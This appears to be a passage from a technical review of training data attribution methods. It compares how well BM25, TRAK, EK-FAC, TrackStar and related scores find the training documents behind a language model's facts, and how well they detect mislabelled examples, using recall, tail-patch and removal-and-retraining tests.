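In the first task, each fact says that an invented function always returns the same invented value. Another language model wrote the documents, each 109 to 170 words long, in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and software tests. The queries have the form "The output of f7(67) is", and the researchers kept this phrase and the numbers from 1 to 100 out of the documents. In the second task, each fact is a rule for sorting objects into two queues. A suitcase might go to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise, whatever its other properties. The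 queries ask about a different noun, such as a valise, with a combination of properties that no document contains.

The researchers varied the number of documents per fact, $N$, from 1 to 50. For the function task, they also made a version with one distractor per document. A distractor is a single line such as "The output of g7(31) is v7". It has the same form as the query and ends in the right answer, but it is about another function.

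The main experiments used 50 facts. The grade was recall among the top $N$ results, where guessing would score about 0.02 at every $N$ without distractors. On the function task without distractors, the results were:

| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
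| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The model had learned the facts. It answered 89% of test questions correctly with one document per fact and all of them with five or more. TRAK's recall still fell from 0.88 to 0.07. Much of that drop comes from compressing each gradient to 4,000 numbers, since recall fell only to 0.51 in the version that kept 126,976.

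The researchers kept the number of training steps at about 1,000 regardless of the number of documents, so the model saw each document 200 times at $N=1$ and four times at $N=50$. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of having more documents from the effect of seeing each one fewer times.

With distractors, TRAK's recall was close to zero at every $N$ and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06, while BM25's still averaged 0.96. On the sorting rules, EK-FAC never exceeded 0.32 and the other gradient methods did worse, while BM25 always scored 1.00. Doubling the number of facts affected most methods less, but EK-FAC's recall on the function task fell from 0.67 to 0.22 at ten documents per fact.

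### Why the gradients miss the evidence

Yu and colleagues split each document's score into contributions from its individual tokens and found two causes. The first is that the gradient of the ordinary loss, cross-entropy, equals the gradient of the negative log-odds multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. If $u$ is the log-odds of that token, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-u})$. Its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-(1-p)$, while the derivative of $-u$ is $-1$.

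The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy shrinks the gradient for a token that the model predicts confidently. At $p=0.99$ the gradient is a hundredth of its full size, compared with half at $p=0.5$.

This is sensible for training, since the model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts. For fact tracing, however, it shrinks the gradient of the tokens that matter most. Once the model has learned that f7 always returns v7, it predicts "v7" almost with certainty wherever a document states the result, so that token has little gradient. The arbitrary input numbers in a document are much harder to predict, so they keep most of their gradient.

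The factor harms the ranking through the training documents rather than the query. A query with a one-token answer has only one $p$, so the factor scales every document's score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Each token in a document has its own $p$, so the factor changes which tokens dominate the document's score.

The second cause is that a document's loss is averaged over its tokens, so a few relevant tokens have to stand out against many irrelevant ones. Suppose ten of a document's 240 tokens give the answer. Measured with log-odds, each of the ten contributes 5 to the score, while the other 230 contribute random amounts around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The relevant tokens then add $50/240\approx0.21$ to the average. This is more than three times the standard deviation of the noise in the average, which is about 0.06, so the document stands out clearly.

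Suppose the model predicts the ten answer tokens at $p=0.99$ and the others very poorly. Under cross-entropy, each answer token contributes 0.05 instead of 5, and together they add only 0.002 to the average, a thirtieth of the noise. Keeping only the ten highest-scored tokens doesn't help, because those will be random tokens. With log-odds, the ten highest would be the answer tokens, and they would average 5, compared with about 2 for the ten highest in an unrelated document of the same length.

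The benchmark's documents show the same pattern. For one document about a sorting rule, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of the items, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Log-odds gave the highest scores to "Cedar" and "Birch", the words that state the outcomes, and the document rose to 12th.

Both weaknesses favor distractors. They have about 12 tokens each, while the real documents have about 240 to 270, so averaging dilutes the distractors far less. The model also predicted them less well. TRAK's factor of $1-p$, with $p$ averaged over a document's tokens, was 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors and 0.007 to 0.009 for the real documents, which gave the distractors at least about 20 times the weight. Dropping this factor raised TRAK's recall from 0.01 to 0.85 at one document per fact, but recall still fell to zero at 50 documents.

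### How much the repairs recover

To address these causes, Yu and colleagues replaced each document's cross-entropy gradient with the gradient of the negative log-odds, and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. They left the curvature estimates of methods such as EK-FAC unchanged. The table gives recall averaged over different numbers of documents per fact.

| Task and method | Original | Top ten tokens only | Log-odds only | Both |
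|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions: Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions: EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors: Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors: EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules: Grad-Dot | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules: EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Changing the loss was enough without distractors, but when they were added, long documents were still at a disadvantage because the scoring divided by their length. Summing the log-odds token scores instead of averaging them raised Grad-Dot's recall from 0.05 to 0.85, so averaging had caused much of the failure.

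The researchers could apply both repairs to six methods, which gained between 35 and 72 percentage points, averaged over the three settings. TrackStar gained the least and stayed at 0.13 with distractors. Someone also has to choose the number of tokens, here ten, and real applications have no labels to tune it on.

The repairs did not close the gap on the sorting rules, where even EK-FAC reached only 0.55 while BM25 scored perfectly. The evidence for these rules may be spread over more tokens, since the best number of tokens to keep was larger. But BM25 also had an advantage on this benchmark unrelated to how well any method estimates influence.

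### What the labels give to BM25

In the function task, a query contains a name like "f7", which appears in every document that states the fact and in no others. BM25 gives rare words a high weight, so matching the name is almost enough to find these documents. Each sorting rule also has its own set of property words, which the query repeats. Yu and colleagues list this word overlap as a limitation and call for datasets in which shared words don't reliably identify the right documents.

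FTRACE-TREX has the same feature, because it counts a sentence as stating a fact only if the sentence contains both the subject and the object. The BM25 query includes the answer as well as the question, so BM25 searches for both the subject and the object. For the query about Kenneth Leighton, BM25's top three results were versions of a sentence about a piano fantasia by the composer. The benchmark counts this as stating that he plays the piano, although the sentence only says that he wrote for it. TracIn's top three were about Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Augustine Bray, and a church on Leighton Road.

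TracIn's results here are worse. They match part of the name but have nothing to do with the musician. Gradient methods can therefore also match names, but less accurately than BM25 does.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found a similar pattern in models trained from scratch on Wikipedia. They looked at facts that a model learned from the full corpus of 4.8 billion tokens but not from a filtered version. The filter removed the sentences that named both of a fact's entities and many that named only one. They then ranked sentences with K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its eigenvalue correction. Of the ten highest-scored sentences for each fact, 19% named both entities and 66% named only one.

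Some of those single-name sentences may have contributed to the answer. A model that often reads about France may favour "France" when a question asks for a country. Others look like errors of the method. About 22% of the top results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

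They also tried a ranking that removes most of BM25's advantage by subtracting a sentence's score for a wrong answer from its score for the right one. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the matches on "Paris" cancel out, leaving only the matches on "France" and "Germany". A sentence that mentions only France then scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France. BM25 fell behind the best gradient method under this ranking, although only 26% of that method's top ten results named both entities. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the right answer alone, BM25 improved substantially.

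### Removing the documents and retraining

Higher recall after the repairs could mean that the scores estimated influence better, or only that they agreed better with the labels. Yu and colleagues checked this on FTRACE-TREX by removing documents and retraining. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, and chose 50 facts that it had learned from the fine-tuning. The benchmark labels 11,522 training examples as stating those facts. For each method, they removed the same number of its highest-scored examples and fine-tuned the original pretrained model again without them. Models retrained with nothing removed correctly answered an average of 86% of the 50 questions about these facts.

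| Examples removed | Share of labelled examples among them | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, both repairs | 28% | 46 |
| Grad-Dot, original | 8% | 7 |
| Grad-Dot, both repairs | 18% | 23 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| All labelled examples | 100% | 9 |

For all three gradient methods, the repaired scores found more of the labelled examples and had a larger effect when the model was retrained. A change that only suited the labels would not have increased the retraining effect, so part of the gap between gradients and word matching was estimation error. Most of the improvement came from switching the loss to log-odds. With that loss, keeping only the top ten tokens changed the accuracy drop by at most six points in either direction.

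BM25's selection included 76% of the labelled examples, far more than any gradient method's, but removing that selection lowered accuracy by only 15 points. Removing every labelled example lowered it by 9 points. These two drops come from three retraining runs each, with standard errors of 5 and 3 points, so the difference between them could be noise. Removing the examples selected by repaired TRAK and EK-FAC lowered accuracy much more, by 40 and 46 points, figures that come from eight runs.

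Park and colleagues reported a similar reversal on FTRACE-TREX in 2023 and concluded that TRAK's low retrieval score was an artifact of the benchmark. The newer experiment only partly supports that conclusion, because the original TRAK lowered accuracy less than BM25 did, and TRAK lowered it more only with the changed loss. However, the set-ups differ. Yu and colleagues gave every method the same number of examples to remove and used one trained model, whereas Park and colleagues averaged over ten.

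Removing the labelled sentences may matter so little because the model had already seen the facts in pretraining. Akyürek and colleagues noted that after pretraining, the right answer can already be among the model's likelier answers even if it isn't the first. Fine-tuning on other sentences might then be enough to make it the first.

Some of the examples that the repaired methods scored highest evidently also taught the model what sort of answer a question calls for, which the benchmark's labels don't record. Removing the examples repaired EK-FAC chose lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind, such as other people's employers, by 14 points, compared with 2 points for BM25's selection. Accuracy on unrelated kinds of fact changed by at most 4 points.

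## Do the documents that state a fact also move the model's answer most?

The documents that state a fact usually aren't the ones that move the model's answer most, at least in the studies that have graded the same retrieved documents on both counts. The removal test on FTRACE-TREX left one doubt, because nobody scored or removed the text that mT5 had read in pretraining. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by searching the pretraining data.

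### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on C4, then scored all 365 million passages in the corpus for each of 5,415 facts. Earlier work on models with billions of parameters had searched only a sample of the pretraining text, and for few queries. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes.

Each query was a template sentence ending in the correct answer, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", whether or not the model would have given that answer. Many queries share a template, so a passage can score highly just for resembling the template. To counter this, TrackStar estimates its curvature correction partly from the queries' own gradients. This gives less weight to the roughly 1,000 directions, out of 65,536, that dominate the gradients of the queries as a group.

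In the results below, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos include TrackStar's optimizer correction but not its curvature correction.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

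BM25's reciprocal rank was twice TrackStar's, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability 2.5 times as much. TrackStar still found a supporting passage for half the facts, so the two lists probably overlap somewhat.

The model had trained on C4 for two epochs, so it had already seen each passage about twice. The tail-patch score therefore measures the effect of one more exposure, which could be small even if the model learned a lot from the passage the first time.

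The test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences allowed a more direct comparison, because its labels identify the sentences that state each fact. Chang and colleagues took tail-patch steps on those sentences too. The labelled sentences scored +0.52%, compared with +0.41% for BM25's results and +0.90% for TrackStar's. A method that retrieved only sentences that state the fact would therefore have scored lower than TrackStar on this test. TrackStar also scored higher than the labelled sentences when the researchers counted only one sentence per fact (+1.90% against +0.89%) and when they reworded the prompts.

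The gap between TrackStar's sentences and the labelled ones depends on whether the model already gets the fact right. For facts it got right, TrackStar's sentences raised the probability about twice as much (+0.69% against +0.32%). For facts it got wrong, the gap was proportionally much smaller (+1.42% against +1.10%). A plain statement of a fact evidently helps more when the model hasn't learned the fact yet.

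### What the other passages contribute

Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten C4 passages for each fact by whether the passage stated the fact and which of the fact's two entities it named, to see what TrackStar retrieved instead of statements. For facts whose entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the results stated the fact, and another 40% contained at least part of one entity's name. Across all facts, 62% of the results contained at least part of the answer.

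Passages that repeat the answer may make the model more likely to produce it. For rarer facts, partial name matches were more common. One query was the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top result was a profile of Alemayehu Mariam, a professor who writes about Ethiopia, and its second was a comment on a song whose title contains both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu". Neither mentions Shumye, but both link his first name to Ethiopia, which would help a model guess where he died.

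Some passages support the answer only through an extra inference. For the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam. Others share only the form of the fact. For the statement that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage says that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw.

A few results look like plain errors. The top-ranked passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit advertises a podcast about comics and 1990s films. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages can score highly by accumulating many weakly related statements, because TrackStar adds up gradients over a whole passage. Saturation may also lower the scores of better passages. Among the most common facts, the share of results that stated the fact fell.

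They also used the model's wrong answers to about 1,600 questions as queries. Only 7% of the top passages stated the model's answer, and many of those answers were in fact correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset expected "comedian". Most of the other passages were partial matches, as one would expect if the model was guessing from names and common answers.

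This analysis describes the passages but doesn't test each kind separately. The tail-patch score is an average over all ten results, so it can't show whether partial name matches raise the probability of the answer as much as passages that state the fact do.

TrackStar's reciprocal rank on the Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating a fact rose with both the number of parameters (from 154 million to 8 billion) and the amount of training. Chang and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on passages that state a fact. But TrackStar's scores may also be less noisy in better models, which would raise its reciprocal rank even if the models learned facts in the same way. The two ways of grading still disagreed at 8 billion parameters, where the labelled sentences had much less effect on the model's answer than the passages TrackStar chose.

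### Does a gradient step favour gradient methods?

TrackStar ranks passages by comparing gradients at the same checkpoint from which the tail-patch test takes its gradient step. It could therefore outperform BM25 because its method resembles the test, rather than because it better identifies how the model learned the fact.

Grad-Dot approximates the effect of such a step. The version in the table also applies the optimizer's correction, although to both gradients instead of only the passage's. It still scored only +0.04%, far below BM25, so resembling the test is not enough for a method to score well on it.

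Chang and colleagues attribute this failure to noise. Without normalisation, the top results are often long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. They were somewhat surprised that dividing the gradients by their lengths raised the tail-patch score, because the test doesn't penalise a passage for having a large effect on everything.

The optimizer may explain part of this. Training used Adafactor, which in its standard form caps the overall size of each update. A passage with a very large gradient would then move the parameters no further than many other passages do, so its effect would depend on the direction of its gradient. Grad-Cos uses cosine similarity, which compares only directions, so it may approximate the test better than Grad-Dot does. If so, Grad-Dot's failure doesn't fully answer the objection.

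Removing each method's top passages and retraining the model would answer the question better. This takes too much compute for an 8-billion-parameter model, but researchers have done it with fine-tuned models.

### Retraining without the top results

Park and colleagues ran the first such comparison on FTRACE-TREX in 2023. They used mT5-small and the benchmark's small candidate sets. TRAK reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, against 0.77 for BM25 and 0.09 for TracIn. (When Chang and colleagues reproduced TRAK, its reciprocal rank was 0.401 with similarly small candidate sets but 0.001 on all 19.6 million sentences.)

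For the removal test, Park and colleagues chose 50 facts that the model answered correctly only after fine-tuning. They removed the 500 highest-scored examples for each fact and fine-tuned the pretrained model again.

| Examples removed | Number removed, out of 1.56 million | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's choices | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled examples | 10,780 | 12% |

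The labelled set was smaller, which might account for part of its weaker effect. But BM25's set was slightly larger than TRAK's and had less than a third of the effect. Each method also selected 500 examples per fact for removal, while the benchmark labels only about 200 per fact here as stating it, so each selection had room for many examples that don't state the fact.

Park and colleagues suggest two ways a model could learn a fact without reading it stated directly. It could combine "The largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza is a city in Egypt". Or it could learn a pattern of language and answer, for example, that a person from Korea is Korean after reading that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. They also mention labelling errors but doubt that these could explain such a large difference.

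They found a similar gap with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples a method chose, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained. The similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 when they removed TRAK's choices and by 0.11 when they removed the training pairs most similar to the target in the model's own embedding space. TracIn uses gradients, but removing its choices had no significant effect, so a gradient-based method can do badly in a removal test.

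Jiao and colleagues added a removal test to their version of FTRACE, which has 285 test facts, each supported by ten of the 6,708 training examples. They removed the ten highest-scored examples from the fine-tuning data and retrained the model. Their gradient method for this test was LESS, which takes the cosine of compressed gradients after an optimizer correction and so is much like the Grad-Cos score in the C4 test.

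| | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall in the top 50** | | | |
| BM25 | 0.780 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Representation similarity | 0.120 | 0.450 | 0.370 |
| LESS | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.036 |
| **Share answered correctly after removal** | | | |
| BM25 | 0.493 | 0.357 | 0.393 |
| Representation similarity | 0.573 | 0.357 | 0.400 |
| LESS | 0.367 | 0.304 | 0.293 |

LESS found far fewer of the labelled examples than BM25 did, but removing the examples LESS selected left fewer correct answers than removing BM25's selections in all three models. The contrast is sharpest for the 8-billion-parameter model, where LESS found under 4% of the labelled examples.

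The size of these effects is uncertain. The researchers kept only questions that the original model had answered consistently in five runs, and a newly trained model might miss some of them even with no data removed. A comparison with random removal would show how many, but the researchers don't report one. The differences between methods are more informative, though they are fairly small for Llama-3.2-1B.

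These experiments partly answer the objection about gradient steps. Removal followed by retraining isn't inherently similar to gradient scoring, as the tail-patch test is, and TRAK and LESS still beat BM25. But these are fine-tuning experiments, and neither tests TrackStar. The original TRAK also lost to BM25 in Yu and colleagues' removal test, so gradient methods don't always do better.

### When no document states the answer

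Jiao and colleagues' own task removes most of the word overlap that helps BM25 on FTRACE. They took facts about 20 entities and replaced the entity with another in half of its training examples. For instance, they replaced Italy with Canada, so one corrupted example states that caciocavallo, a cheese, comes from Canada. The full training set has 5,473 examples, including 3,000 unrelated facts.

After fine-tuning, the model sometimes makes the same substitution on questions it hasn't seen. For example, it may answer "Canada" instead of "Italy" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died. These wrong answers become the queries, and the task is to find the corrupted examples that caused them. The query shares only its answer with the caciocavallo example, and a search for "Canada" also returns true statements about Canada.

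For the removal test, the researchers deleted the ten highest-scored examples per entity, retrained the model, and counted how often it still gave the corrupted answer. A lower figure means the removed examples mattered more. DataInf and EK-FAC both approximate influence functions. DataInf needs less compute, but neither could run on the largest model.

| Method | Pythia-1B: recall in top 50 | Pythia-1B: still corrupted | Llama-3.2-1B: recall in top 50 | Llama-3.2-1B: still corrupted | Llama-3.1-8B: recall in top 50 | Llama-3.1-8B: still corrupted |
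|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.179 | 0.236 | 0.222 | 0.313 | 0.273 |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.133 | 0.552 | 0.283 | 0.625 | 0.202 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.466 | 0.170 | 0.465 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.325 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.493 | 0.127 | 0.584 | 0.102 | 0.626 | 0.010 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.148 | 0.491 | 0.230 |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.155 | 0.475 | 0.194 | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.155 | 0.485 | 0.148 | – | – |

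BM25 now has the lowest recall on both of the smaller models. On Llama-3.1-8B, though, Grad-Dot found fewer corrupted examples than BM25 and had a much lower mean reciprocal rank (0.303 against 0.826). Removing the examples selected by Grad-Dot also had less effect than removing BM25's on both Llama models. Grad-Cos uses the same gradients and did best on both, so normalising them matters a great deal here, as it did on C4.

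On the largest model, recall and removal effect ranked the five methods in the same order. Jiao and colleagues consider such agreement an advantage of their task over FTRACE, but the agreement is incomplete. On Llama-3.2-1B, representation similarity had the third-highest recall but the weakest removal effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, its recall was nearly equal to that of Grad-Cos, but the corrupted answer survived in 20% of cases after the documents it chose were removed, compared with 1% for Grad-Cos.

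No training example says that Ferrero died in Canada. The labels instead mark the examples that taught the model to make the substitution, so recall comes much closer to measuring influence. It is unsurprising, then, that the two grades agree better here than on FTRACE. For the same reason, the reversal in recall doesn't mean that gradients are better than word matching at finding statements of a fact.

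The results for the smaller models come from very few questions. The benchmark's proportions imply about 275 held-out questions, and Pythia-1B gave the corrupted answer to only 9% of them, or roughly 25. On that model, the methods differ by one or two questions in the removal test. Llama-3.1-8B gave the corrupted answer to 44%, or about 120, so the gap between Grad-Cos and BM25 on that model is unlikely to be due to chance. As with FTRACE, there is no comparison with random removal.

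### Removing the statements before pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues did retrain models from scratch, though on a smaller scale than Chang and colleagues' experiment. Their GPT-2-style models have at most 356 million parameters. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the same corpus without the examples that had a certain property. If only the first model showed the corresponding behaviour, they concluded that it had learned the behaviour from the removed examples. They then checked how many of those examples each attribution method found.

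For facts, the researchers used 3,221 relations whose two entities appear together in at least ten Wikipedia sentences. A model counted as knowing a fact if it ranked the right answer above all the alternatives, about 30 on average, in three different wordings. The full model knew 20.5% of these facts, or about 660. The researchers then removed 2.3 million sentences, including every sentence they could find that named both entities of a known fact.

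The retrained model failed on only 261 of those facts and still answered about 60% of them correctly. Overall accuracy fell by just 3.2 percentage points, partly because the retrained model got some other facts right that the original had got wrong. For example, with sentences about Warsaw removed, "Warsaw" no longer competed with "Prague" as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

This is direct evidence that a model can often pick the right answer without the sentences that state it. Some statements probably survived the filter, which can miss unusual names for an entity, and a model can also get a multiple-choice question right with a good guess. But the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the 261 losses may reflect chance rather than the missing sentences. They cite two other studies in which models also recalled some facts after the matching sentences had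 been removed or where none had existed.

The 261 lost facts make a fairer test for attribution methods, because the model seems to have needed the filtered sentences to learn them. Even for these facts, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten results named both entities. That figure may understate how well the method did, because some of its single-entity results may be among the sentences whose removal made the model lose the fact.

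The researchers applied the same procedure to four grammatical patterns, using models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. Each test pair has a correct sentence and an incorrect one, and the model should assign a higher probability to the correct one. The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between each one's score for the correct sentence and its score for the incorrect one. The table gives results for the largest training set.

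| Pattern | Example pair | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Correct results in K-FAC's top ten | BM25 compared with K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75% | 50% | 30% | Better (100%) |
| Words that need a negative or similar context | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% | 54% | 51% | Worse |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% | 91% | 86% | Worse |
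| Word order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% | 45% | 50% | About equal |

K-FAC did better than TrackStar and Grad-Cos on all four patterns, while TrackStar did best on facts. The methods did best on quantifiers after "there", although filtering those sentences out had the smallest effect on accuracy. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples of this pattern.

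BM25 scores perfectly on reflexive pronouns largely because the researchers identified the relevant sentences by searching for the pronouns themselves. In the example pair, every word except "himself" and "herself" cancels out, so BM25 ranks sentences with "himself" first, and all of them count as correct. For "anymore", the same subtraction leaves only "not", which appears in many sentences without "anymore". BM25's result for the "which" questions is hard to interpret because both sentences in the example contain the same words and BM25 ignores word order.

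More training didn't generally bring these rankings closer to the labels, unlike what Chang and colleagues found for facts. For reflexive pronouns, K-FAC found a clearly higher share of correct sentences with the smaller training sets. For the other patterns, the amount of training made only a modest difference.

Many of K-FAC's remaining results were related to the pattern without containing it. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it shows that "his" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing such sentences, but they cite concurrent work by William Dai and others that did, for 15 grammatical patterns. Dai and colleagues used influence functions to choose among the sentences that the filters had not matched. Removing the most influential of these lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

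## Why do simple similarity scores do well at cleaning and selecting data?

Simple similarity scores do well at cleaning data when the bad examples resemble one another, as unsafe chatbot answers do. But scores that compare only the inputs do badly at finding examples that are merely mislabeled. Researchers usually use self-influence to find those.

### Self-influence and wrong labels

With Grad-Dot, an example's self-influence is the squared length of its gradient. In a classifier's last layer, the gradient is the hidden state $h$ multiplied by the model's error, which is the difference between the class probabilities $p$ and the label $y$ (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the others). For that layer,

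$$\lVert\nabla\ell(z)\rVert^2=\lVert p-y\rVert^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2$$

With two classes, a clean image whose label gets a probability of 0.99 has an error term of 0.0002. A mislabelled image whose label gets 0.01 has an error term of 1.96, almost 10,000 times as large. This difference shrinks if the model memorises the wrong label, because the mislabelled image then has a small error term too.

A curvature correction changes what self-influence measures. Suppose that $m$ training examples have the same compressed gradient, at right angles to the gradients of all other examples. If we ignore the factor $1-p$, TRAK gives each of them a self-influence of $1/m$, however long the gradient is, so an example with a unique gradient scores 1 and each of a hundred examples that share a gradient scores 0.01. Mislabelled examples tend to have gradients that are both long and unusual, because they pair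 an ordinary image with a label that such images rarely have.

Correctly labelled examples can be unusual too. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranked images from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, by self-influence without corrupting any labels. The top results included 3s that look like malformed 8s, and 7s that look like 4s or 9s. Someone auditing the data would want to see these images, but they count as false alarms in a detection test.

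Some evidence suggests that an example's counterfactual effect is related to whether its label is wrong. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) flipped 20% of the labels in several datasets and measured how a trained model changed when further training left out one example. On one dataset, this effect separated flipped from unflipped labels almost perfectly.

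Still, the detection test uses only the $n$ scores of examples with themselves, out of the $n^2$ pairs in a training set of $n$ examples. A method could get all $n$ right and rank every other pair randomly. Gradient length alone, for instance, contains no information about which outputs an example affects.

The test may also distinguish poorly between the methods. When Yang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in samples of 1,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, all the methods they compared had similar AUCs.

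In *dattri*, Deng and colleagues ran detection, leave-one-out and LDS tests on the same kinds of model, each trained on 5,000 images. The models were a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network) with 110,000, and an image network, ResNet-9, with 4.8 million.

| Model | Detection (AUC) | Leave-one-out | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | Most methods above 0.5, some close to 1 | All methods above 0, influence functions mostly best | All methods above 0, influence functions mostly best |
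| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | Most methods above 0.5, some close to 1 | No method does well | Most methods far lower than on logistic regression; TRAK with 50 models best |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 or its cat-and-dog subset | Only TRAK clearly above 0.5 | Not run | Only TRAK clearly above 0 |

The gap is clearest for the multilayer perceptron, where several methods found the mislabelled digits almost perfectly but none predicted the effect of removing a single example well. Deng and colleagues partly blame the leave-one-out test, which they consider a poor measure for non-linear models, but most methods' LDS also fell sharply. The ResNet-9 results show that detection isn't always easy either.

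The ranking of two methods can also reverse from one test to another. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) tested methods on finding mislabelled images and on whether their highest-scored examples belong to the class the model predicted. On MNIST, influence functions scored 0.991 on the first test and 0.107 on the second, while gradient similarity scored 0.030 and 0.979. Guessing would score 0.5 and 0.1. Gradient similarity's 0.030 means that it ranked the mislabelled images almost last, so reversing its list would have found nearly all of them. The contrast was weaker on CIFAR-10, where influence functions did well on both tests (0.907 and 0.835).

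### Looking for harm to other predictions

A researcher with some trusted data can look for mislabeled training examples by ranking them by how much they seem to harm predictions on that data, instead of by self-influence. Ranking by harm uses scores between different examples, which the usual detection test ignores.

Li and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of them mislabelled, and 5,000 trusted images. They measured harm by the loss, by the correct class's logit (its score before conversion into a probability), and by the margin between that logit and the highest competing one. LiSSA approximates influence functions.

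| Method and behaviour measured | AUC | Share mislabelled, top 1% | Share mislabelled, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.497 | 19% | 20% |
| Representation similarity | 0.532 | 25% | 22% |
| TracIn, loss | 0.501 | 81% | 54% |
| TracIn, logit | 0.716 | 97% | 83% |
| LiSSA, loss | 0.759 | 96% | 65% |
| LiSSA, logit | 0.642 | 99.5% | 49% |
| LiSSA, margin | 0.742 | 99% | 78% |

Representation similarity did little better than guessing, as expected of a score that ignores labels. The other rows show that results depend on the metric and on whether the method uses the loss or the logit. TracIn with the loss had an AUC no better than chance, although 81% of its top 1% were mislabelled. AUC weighs the whole list equally, while someone checking labels by hand sees only the top. Switching from loss to logit helped TracIn and hurt LiSSA, so the best behaviour to measure depends on the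 method.

Li and colleagues also removed the 10% of examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points with TracIn's logit ranking, by 1.1 with its loss ranking and by 2.2 with LiSSA's margin ranking. Removing examples at random or by similarity lowered accuracy. Here the rankings that detected more mislabelled images also made the retrained model better.

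### Tests that untrained models pass

Attribution scores can be useful even when they come from a model that has learned nothing from its data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* computed scores from networks with random parameters and found that TRAK, influence functions and TracIn all beat chance on both LDS and the detection of flipped labels. TRAK did best, and improved as it averaged over more untrained networks. A fourth method, representer point selection, stayed close to chance.

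In a removal test, the researchers trained a small network on 500 images, removed the examples that a method scored highest for a given prediction, and retrained. This flipped more predictions than removing random examples did, even when the scores came from an untrained network.

The study found much the same with a language model. TRAK scores from GPT-2 had an LDS of 0.182 before the model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and 0.161 after. The gap is small (the same study gives 0.169 for fine-tuned GPT-2 in another experiment), but fine-tuning evidently didn't help. The researchers then fine-tuned on the 60% of the training data with the highest scores. Both sets of scores beat random selection by about the same amount.

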